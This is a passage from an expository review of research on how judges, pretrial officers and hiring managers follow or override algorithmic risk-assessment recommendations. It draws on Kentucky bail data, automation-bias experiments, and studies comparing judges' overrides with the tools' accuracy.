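The other comparison is limited to people who scored close to the cutoff of 14. After June 2011, people just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. They were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Since 16 per cent of people who scored 14 avoided money bail, this is an increase of about 40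 per cent.

| Line between risk levels | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (recommendation changes here after the law) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

(Each gap is the extra chance, in percentage points, of avoiding money bail just below the line.)

### How much of the rise belongs to the advice

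The law also required officers to mention the risk level in every call. Previously, they could leave it out. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the word "moderate" or "high" for the first time.

Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges used the label before the law. Everyone near that line receives the same recommendation, so the gap between the two sides reflects the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. If the label has its full effect only when a judge hears it, judges must have been using it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

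The 6.2 points therefore include about a fifth of the label's effect at the higher line. That effect is unknown, but it is at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), which assumes that the label caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the law. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, the 30 to 40 per cent increase that Albright reports.

The 50 per cent rise covers everyone rated low or moderate, while the range of 30 to 40 per cent applies only to people with scores near 14, where the unadjusted figure was 40 per cent. The range is therefore not a share of the 50 per cent rise.

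Albright could not calculate an adjusted figure for the whole group, and instead checked the people for whom a label should matter least. These were defendants with a misdemeanour charge and 0 points, who made up 7 per cent of cases. Any judge could see without the label that they were low-risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

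The evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which lasted less than three months, so the early gaps are imprecise. The 80 per cent figure depends on a 2.0-point change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure also holds only if judges used the labels equally often at both lines. But the rise for low- and moderate-risk cases is large and sudden, and there was no comparable rise for high-risk cases.

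Kentucky's judges responded to advice that came with no new prediction. It is harder to show that they did so to avoid blame. Albright's model assumes that the recommendation told judges nothing beyond the risk level, but a judge may not know how many moderate-risk people miss court, and could reasonably infer from the law that few enough do to justify release. The misdemeanour defendants with 0 points count against this explanation, since judges had little to learn about them. Their cases do not rule out obedience, though. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have thought that they should respect its wishes whether or not anyone would blame them. Others may have preferred not to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. Albright concludes only that the results are "consistent with" a change in judges' incentives.

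Other studies of recommendations separate the explanations less well. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that sentences changed when arithmetic mistakes made the sentencing guidelines' recommendations too high or too low. A judge who did not notice the mistake might have followed the number out of fear, habit or a belief that it was right. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

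### The recommendation as a reference point

Albright's judges gain protection by following advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the penalty for defying it. Recall the official who detains a person when the chance of a new arrest exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of a needless detention and *b* the harm of a bad release. Now suppose that the tool recommends detention. If the official releases the person anyway and an arrest follows, the official suffers an additional personal cost, Δ. The threshold for detention falls to

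*a*/(*a* + *b* + Δ).

If *a*, *b* and Δ are equal, the risk above which a judge orders detention falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. A judge who puts someone's risk at 40 per cent then orders detention even though they believe release would do less harm.

The extra penalty can come from outside, through audits, lawsuits or bad publicity. It can also be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and what counts as a loss depends on what they compare the result with. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that officials compare their results with what following the recommendation would have produced. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ equals *b*, which gives the 33 per cent threshold above when *a* and *b* are equal.

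We would therefore expect officials to defer most when they are unsure, because an error is then most likely whatever they do, and to ignore bad advice when they are certain about a case, because they then have no error to fear. In between, officials disregard some of the information that only they have, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make decisions worse on average than they would be with no recommendation.

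They also consider a simpler deterrent, a burden such as paperwork that officials face whenever they depart from a recommendation, rightly or wrongly. Officials may then follow advice they know is mistaken, which the main model does not allow. The Polish job-centre clerks may have been in this position.

Evidence from Kentucky helps to distinguish whether judges follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame or because they fear punishment for defying them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a release recommendation adds a penalty for needlessly detaining someone against the advice but does not reduce the penalty for a bad release. As they point out, nobody sees how a jailed person would have behaved outside. If judges followed advice only for fear of outside criticism, they would therefore respond little to Kentucky's lenient recommendations. Their large response better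 fits Albright's explanation, that recommendations protect them from blame, or a private dislike of going against advice, which does not depend on outside criticism.

### When fear of blame leads to an override

A recommendation protects an official from blame only if other people accept it as an excuse, and several of the pretrial officers in Riley's study did not expect them to. One refused to recommend release for people charged with child sex offences "based just on the optics", although such defendants often have no criminal record. Another did the same in rape cases, explaining that if the judge then chose release, the judge would be responsible. These officers overrode lenient advice to avoid blame, which is also why, in Albright's account, Kentucky's judges followed it.

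The difference may come from whom people see as the source of the advice. A Kentucky judge could point to a statute. In Virginia, the court received the recommendation in a report from the pretrial agency, and prosecutors sometimes blamed the officer who had prepared it. After this happened several times, one agency added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendations were automatic and did not represent its staff's opinions.

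Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they already prefer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who selectively invoked scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. These judges faced heavy caseloads, public scrutiny and a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions. Whenever the tool had given harsh advice, these decisions would appear in the case file as following the recommendation. The score may have had no influence, or it may have made harsh decisions more common by making them easier to announce.

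### Trusting and distrusting machines

The reasons so far would apply equally to advice from a colleague, but psychologists have also looked for reactions specific to machines. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's.

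*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with an AI's suggestions, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

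These radiologists seem to have trusted AI too much, while those studied by Agarwal and colleagues trusted it too little. The findings are compatible, because a radiologist who gives too little weight to usually good advice will still make extra mistakes when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues counted errors in cases where they had made the AI wrong, so any reliance on it did damage. Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave the AI's predictions with the weight those predictions deserved.

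People who follow wrong advice from a machine might have followed it from a person too, so researchers need to compare responses to the same advice under different labels. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans but told some of them that it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Madhavan and Wiegmann, however, found that people penalized a machine expert more heavily than a human expert for the same rate of errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* calls it unsettled whether the source of advice matters.

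In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in government decisions. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but this did not happen among the 605 participants in the first experiment or the 904 in the second.

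Participants in the second experiment were also more likely to follow advice when it fitted a stereotype about a group, to a similar degree whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor a preference for advice that fitted the stereotype. The researchers suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to police childcare benefits. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be more careful in a survey about discrimination than at work.

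### Tools that officials leave unused

Some officials hardly look at the advice, so they don't react to it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders, the lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own, software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

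Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to several reasons. The lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help enough to be worth the trouble. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate than they were without that information. Others were put off by ethical questions about its design. The distrust over missing information may be an ordinary mistake about evidence rather than algorithm aversion. The lawyers knew what the software had left out, and may have overestimated how much those facts improved their own predictions.

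Pennsylvania's judges responded similarly to a sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal justice system and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Riley cites this work as evidence that local norms and the way courts circulate information affect whether people use a tool. Judges are unlikely to use a report that doesn't reach them at the right moment, whatever they think of algorithms.

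### Which explanations field data can separate

Court records are most useful when a recommendation changes and the score stays the same, as in Kentucky, because researchers can then separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a new prediction. The trials in Dane County and Utah cannot separate these effects on their own, because judges there received the scores and the recommendation together.

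The effect of fear of blame is harder to isolate. Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Albright notes that this fits a fear of blame, since such a case draws attention to lenient judges. But the judges may also have started to think that defendants were more dangerous. A better test would compare judges who face an election soon with other judges, in cases with the same scores and recommendations.

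A change in how often people override a system does not show why they do it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI system for blood clots in the lung in their ordinary work. Their disagreement with it dropped sharply and then levelled off. They may have learned when the system was right or stopped checking. To find out whether people react differently to advice because it comes from a machine, researchers would need to present the same advice as human in some cases and automated in others, and courts do not label their reports that way.

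Some overrides also don't appear in the records. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should not override more than 15 per cent of recommendations, and some officers avoid the limit by writing their objections into the report instead. One officer told Riley about changing the answers on employment and drug history in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new result. In those cases, the file would show that the officer had followed the tool.

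Private information and different aims are especially hard to tell apart as reasons for an override, because both lead officials to override some recommendations and accept others with the same score. Later outcomes can help distinguish them. If a judge releases people against the tool's advice because of facts that lower their risk, those people should get into less trouble than their scores predict. There is no reason to expect this when the judge releases people out of mercy.

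## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

An override removes an error if the official is right about the case and adds one if the official is wrong. Override rates do not show which happens more often, so researchers have to look at what people did after the decisions, and much of that information is missing from the records.

### The same adherence, three levels of accuracy

Suppose a tool and an official each answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases. The tool is right in 800 and the official, working alone, in 700. They disagree in 300 cases. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. The tool is right in 200 of these cases and the official in 100. In the 700 cases where they agree, both are right 600 times and both are wrong 100 times.

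If the official now sees the tool's answers and follows them in half of the 300 disagreements, decisions match the tool in 850 of the 1,000 cases (the 700 agreements plus 150), so adherence is 85 per cent. Accuracy depends on which 150 disagreements the official follows the tool in.

| How the official picks | Follows, tool right | Follows, tool wrong | Overrides, tool wrong | Overrides, tool right | Accuracy |
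|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75% |
| As well as possible | 150 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 85% |
| As badly as possible | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 65% |

(The middle columns cover the 300 disagreements. Accuracy also counts the 600 cases where both are right.)

In all three rows, the official follows 85 per cent of the tool's recommendations. An official who picks at random which ones to override does better than they would alone but worse than the tool. One who picks well does better than the tool, and one who picks badly does worse than they would alone.

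Overrides improve on the tool's accuracy only if more than half of them are right, because each wrong override cancels the gain from a right one. The official here is right in only a third of the disagreements, so overriding at random would lower accuracy. But an official who is less accurate than the tool overall can still improve on it by overriding only in the right cases. If this official overrode the tool in exactly the 100 cases where it was wrong and they were right, accuracy would reach 90 per cent.

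### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the example we know who was right, but courts usually learn outcomes only for people the judge released. This is called the selective labels problem. If a judge detains someone against the tool's advice, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

Even the observed outcomes are easy to misread. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, people whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than people whom judges released in line with it. Some gap would exist even if judges had picked out the safest of the people the tool had rated as riskier, so the gap alone doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes. Whether they were mistakes depends partly on how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

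One way to fill the gap is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac did this when they simulated outcomes under Virginia's sentencing tool, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. The assumption is risky because it ignores what the judge knew beyond the score. If a judge detains a man because of an alarming police account, he may well be more dangerous than released people with the same score. If so, treating him as equally safe makes the judge's decision look worse than it was.

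We can't tell much from the data about what share of judges did worse than the tool without assuming how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues tried both extremes, supposing first that no detained defendant would have got into trouble and then that all of them would have. They found that the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

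Judges also release different numbers of people than tools recommend, which makes their results hard to compare even when all the outcomes are known. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 10 per cent. The tool recommends releasing 85, of whom 10 would do the same, or about 12 per cent. The judge's rate may be lower only because the judge released fewer people. For a fair comparison, we can lower the tool's risk cutoff until it also recommends releasing 70. If 5 of those 70 would miss court or be arrested again, the tool's misconduct rate is about 7 per cent, so it sorts defendants by risk better than the judge does.

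Angelova and colleagues measure the effect of a judge's discretion in this way, as

*M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people released. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but draws the line elsewhere scores zero, however many recommendations that judge overrides. A positive number means that the judge's ranking is worse than the tool's, and a negative number means that it is better. The measure deliberately leaves open how many people a court should release.

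### Using other judges to fill in the missing outcomes

Court records show the misconduct rate among defendants the judge released, but not what the rate would have been had the judge followed the tool, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate that rate using similar defendants whom other judges released.

Cases in this city go to whichever judge is on shift, so assignment is close to random, which economists call quasi-random. After adjusting for differences between shifts, the researchers can treat each judge's defendants as a fair sample of everyone who came to court.

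The tool recommended releasing 84.5 per cent of defendants. If one judge had released every such defendant who came before them, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be a good estimate for the whole group. Where no judge did so, the researchers extrapolate. They plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a straight line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for this group and 14.7 per cent for all defendants, including those the tool recommended detaining.

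Repeating this at other score cutoffs gives the tool's misconduct rate for release rates from just under 70 to 100 per cent. The researchers can then compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates, the misconduct rate would have been 2.4 percentage points lower (standard error 0.5), a difference of about 300 offences a year.

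Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. In the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025, they report the same 90 and 10 per cent figures and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

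Luck alone would make some judges look good and others bad, so the researchers adjusted these shares for chance. They also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that some judges did consistently better than others. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the tool's in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

These judges saw the tool's advice, so the study compares judges using the tool with the tool alone. It doesn't show whether the judges would have done better or worse without the tool. The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), by contrast, compared an algorithm with decisions judges had made without its advice.

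### Which of these numbers to trust

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain than the claim that most did worse than the tool. The standard error is 14.1 percentage points for the first and 6.1 for the second, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent.

The best evidence for the first claim is that misconduct rates among those released were about the same whether judges released 75 or 95 per cent of defendants. If strict judges had been detaining the riskiest people, the defendants they released should have behaved better than those released by lenient judges. Instead, the extra people whom strict judges detained seem to have been no riskier than the people they released.

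The averages suggest, surprisingly, that judges detained safer defendants than they released, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish this. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among released defendants and would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released, which implies a rate of about 9 per cent for the 17 per cent who were detained. However, the 14.7 per cent figure has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points for such a small group, so the detained defendants could easily have been as risky as the rest.

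Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But more people would have missed court or been arrested again: about 15 of every 100 defendants, compared with about 13 under the judges' decisions.

The tool was only slightly better than chance at these release rates. Following its release recommendations gives a rate of 13.8 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for random selection. When a court releases 85 per cent of people, even a good ranking can't change the average much. Judges did badly against this modest standard, but an error of about one percentage point in the extrapolation would change that finding.

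The main danger is that the most lenient judges might also be the most skilled. Their low misconduct rates would then pull the line down at its lenient end, making both the tool and random selection look better than they are. To reduce this risk, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best or worst about the defendants that judge did not release. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. This check works well because at the lower scores there was usually at least one judge who released everybody.

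Replacing the tool with a more advanced machine-learning model lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, much less than the 2.4 points lost through overrides.

### What the better judges do differently

To find out what makes a judge good at overriding, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges with at least a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the tool. The high-skill group contains everyone else, so it probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the tool. On average, low-skill judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the tool's, and high-skill judges had rates 1.5 points below.

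The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for people with similar records. A court trying to improve decisions by disciplining the judges who overrode the tool most often would therefore have disciplined the wrong judges.

The difference seems to come from how judges use information outside the score. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the same recorded facts the tool uses. Following these predictions would have given both groups almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, while high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever else the high-skill judges took into account must have helped.

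Some of this other information was in the report that judges read before the hearing. Compared with high-skill judges, low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom pretrial staff had flagged as a possible danger, although these facts did predict misconduct.

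Low-skill judges also became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the tool recommended releasing, and they did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those released.

These habits explain only part of the gap. When the researchers added the report's other details to their model, it accounted for just 1.0 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 points. That is puzzling, because judges in this city usually decide from the report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. They may be reacting to details the researchers' categories missed, such as the exact wording of a charge. Or much of the remaining gap may come from inconsistency, with a judge treating similar people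 differently from one day to the next.

Another possible explanation for some high-skill judges' lower misconduct rates is that supervision or treatment kept the people they released out of trouble. For people with the same score, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. The comparison with the tool cannot separate the effect of these conditions from skill at choosing whom to release.

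A court could not easily identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and with that many tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about a third of the time.

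In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail. This fits the court data, but 28 people are too few to base a training programme on.

Overrides can also catch a tool's errors. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline whose staff were more likely to override scores that the software had miscalculated.

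### Judges who follow often and judges who follow seldom

A simpler approach is to compare judges who usually follow recommendations with judges who usually don't. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) for the research institute RAND, found that judges differed widely in how often they did so. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time.

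Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, but recidivism did not differ between the two groups. Anwar and colleagues report the recidivism rate for all defendants assigned to each group of judges, including those who stayed in jail. This avoids much of the selective labels problem because the researchers don't need to guess what any particular detained person would have done.

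The harsh overrides had no measurable effect on public safety, which is surprising because jail prevents some offences by keeping people locked up. Either the people whom the stricter judges detained posed little risk, or detention led them to commit about as many offences later as it prevented at the time.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who seldom follow the tool's advice could release more people without affecting public safety. This conclusion depends on those judges seeing similar defendants to the judges who follow it often, or on a good adjustment for the differences. The area a judge represents helps predict how often the judge follows the tool, and areas differ in crime and policing as well as in judges.

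In the mid-Atlantic city, judges and the tool released almost the same share of people, and the overrides did harm because judges chose the wrong people to release. In the RAND study, by contrast, the judges who seldom followed release recommendations mainly detained more people. A court could solve that problem by persuading them to be more lenient, even if they never got better at judging which defendants were riskier.

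### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The same question arises when companies test job applicants, where outcomes are easier to measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

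These firms wanted workers who would stay. The typical hire spent the first few weeks in paid training and left after about three months. Introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed by about 25 per cent, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while someone with a higher rating went unhired. On average, managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, the opposite of what we would expect if they were acting on something they had spotted in interviews. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time, even compared with managers at the same location with similar applicants.

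Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers sometimes hired an applicant they had passed over in an earlier month, so the two hires can be compared. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

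The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicant turned the job down and the manager hired the next best person. The pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In these firms, the managers who made the most exceptions had the worst results, but in the mid-Atlantic court, judges' override rates were unrelated to their skill. Limiting overrides might therefore help employers like these but do little for the court. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful when they are hiring for complex jobs or work alongside the people they hire.

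### Mistakes or other aims

All these studies measure overrides against an outcome the researchers chose, so officials with other aims can look mistaken. A judge might release a woman with a high risk score because only she can look after her children. When the researchers compare the judge with the tool at the same release rate, they count that release as a bad prediction, even if the judge knew the risk.

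In hiring, managers who made more exceptions do not appear to have given up length of service to get more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and the people these managers hired were no more productive. If anything, their output was slightly lower.

The law told the mid-Atlantic judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so they had less room to pursue other aims. They may still have ignored the law, or cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. So Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only violent arrests, and found similar results each time. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

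The researchers also tested whether sympathy towards particular groups explained why judges did worse than the tool. If judges were just more lenient with young people, for example, they should do about as well as the tool at ranking young people against each other. But at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool within every group examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. The judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since those who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

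These checks can't detect a judge's aim that depends on facts outside the data, such as the woman's children. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges had such aims, the study would show only that they fell short of what the law required, not that they misjudged the risk.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, starts from this objection and asks what it would take to prove that a judge made a mistake. If every fact about a defendant may affect how much the judge wants to release them, no pattern of decisions can prove a mistake, because some set of preferences will always explain it. The same is true if we assume nothing about how detained people would have behaved if released.

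Rambachan assumes that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's estimate of risk. For example, a judge might treat defendants of different races differently out of prejudice, but use past missed court dates only to predict future ones. Comparing quasi-randomly assigned judges then gives an upper limit on how many detained people would have missed court if released.

Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, a judge releases people with one kind of record, and 40 per cent of them miss court. The judge detains people with another kind of record, at most 30 per cent of whom would have missed court if released. If the record matters to the judge only as a sign of risk, no preference or private information can justify both decisions, so the judge must have misjudged the risk.

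By this test, at least 20 per cent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. The test doesn't show that the rest decided well. The figure is compatible with the 90 per cent from the mid-Atlantic city because Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions no preference allowed by the test could explain, while Angelova and colleagues count every judge estimated to do worse than the tool.

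Judges made most of their mistakes on defendants at the extremes, not distinguishing enough between those who were clearly low-risk and those who were clearly high-risk. This is perhaps surprising, but Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) argue in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predictions of this kind are extremely difficult for everyone, including experienced judges.

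Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's. The simulation scored each approach by combining the share of defendants detained with the share of released defendants who missed court, and assumed the worst about unobserved outcomes. Using the algorithm only at the extremes of risk, where the judges' mistakes occurred, was never worse than leaving every decision to the judges, and improved the score by up to 20 per cent. Using it for every decision could make the score up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight detention received. Human judgement was apparently useful in the middle range, where risk is harder to predict.

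A tool can also do worse than officials because of where its designers set the threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of Dane County by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which the PSA's recommendations produced more errors than the commissioners' own decisions, mainly by recommending unnecessary cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the commissioners set it, so the analysis did not compare them at equal release rates. The PSA could have ranked people by risk as well as the commissioners did and still produced more unnecessary cash bail.

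Mistakes are much harder to tell from other aims in sentencing than in bail decisions. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider punishment, deterrence and mercy as well as future crime, so a lenient sentence followed by a new offence is not necessarily a mistake. Rambachan's method needs at least one fact that matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. A person's criminal record can plausibly be that fact in bail decisions, but not in sentencing, where a long record is also a reason to punish someone more.

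## Why an accurate tool can leave outcomes unchanged

When researchers compare a tool's choices with a judge's, they estimate what would happen if the tool made the decisions. But in a court that adopts the tool, judges see its score and then decide for themselves. Whether fewer people miss court, commit crimes or sit in jail depends on how many decisions judges change because of the score, and on the effects of those changes.

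### Three terms to multiply

We can write the change in an outcome, such as the number of missed court dates, as

change in outcomes = *D* × *s* × *e*,

where *D* is the number of cases in which the advice differs from the unaided decision, *s* is the share of those cases in which the official switches to the advice, and *e* is the average effect of a switch on the outcome.

Suppose a judge receives a tool's recommendations for 1,000 defendants and would have made the same decision anyway in 700 cases. In the other 300, the judge switches to the tool's recommendation a fifth of the time, or in 60 cases. If one in ten of those 60 defendants would come to court after a cash bail order but miss it after a signature bond, and the rest would do the same thing either way, the tool changes 6 outcomes among the 1,000 defendants.

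The numbers of disagreements and switches are close to those in the Dane County trial. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but the Dane County and Utah trials also suggest that bail deters a small share of people.

The court's total could change by at most 6. If the judge had switched 4 of these 6 people to signature bonds and 2 to cash bail, the court would record 4 more missed dates from the first group and 2 fewer from the second, a net increase of 2. If the judge had switched 3 people in each direction, the total would not change, even though the tool had changed 60 orders and the behaviour of 6 people.

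Even a change of 6 in 1,000 is hard to detect. If 30 per cent of defendants normally miss court, researchers would need about 90,000 defendants with the score and another 90,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

(The formula leaves out cases in which seeing the score moves an official away from the advice. Those would need a similar product of their own.)

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little throughout. Perhaps the judges changed too few decisions to affect the overall misconduct rate, or perhaps most of the additional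 defendants they detained would not have committed misconduct if released.

### What validation studies measure

Courts usually justify a tool with a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores got into trouble more often. In June 2011, just as Kentucky courts began to apply the new bail law, the state's court administrators announced that a validation study by the JFA Institute had ranked their checklist among the best in the nation (*Federal study validates risk-assessment tool used by Kentucky courts for pretrial release*, 2011).

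None of the usual validation statistics measures *D*, *s* or *e*. An AUC is calculated from scores and outcomes, without using the judge's unaided decision. Suppose a tool with an AUC of 0.70 recommends exactly what the judges in one county would have decided anyway. *D* is then zero, and the advice changes nothing. In another county with similar defendants but much harsher judges, the same tool's recommendations could differ from half of the judges' unaided decisions, and its AUC could still be 0.70.

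The share of switches, *s*, depends on what officials heard in the hearing, whom they expect to take the blame, and whether they read the printout. A validation study doesn't measure *s*, because it uses old case files and can be finished before any official has seen a score.

A tool can predict perfectly who will miss court without helping a judge prevent it. Suppose half of a court's defendants will attend every hearing and the other half will miss one, whatever kind of bond they get. A tool that scored everyone in the second half higher than everyone in the first would have a perfect AUC of 1. But if all the defendants can pay their bail, moving them from a signature bond to cash bail would not prevent any missed hearings.

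Prediction is more useful when the choice is between release and jail. A person in jail cannot skip court, so the benefit of detaining someone depends directly on how likely that person was to miss court. Researchers have forecast the largest gains for this choice.

### A forecast that assumes obedience

The best-known forecast comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 simulation of bail decisions in New York City. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. The team estimated how jailed people would have behaved if released by looking at similar people whom more lenient judges had released. They tried a range of assumptions for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

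They then simulated replacing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. Crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The gains came from the judges' inconsistency. When strict judges jailed more people, they drew the extra defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

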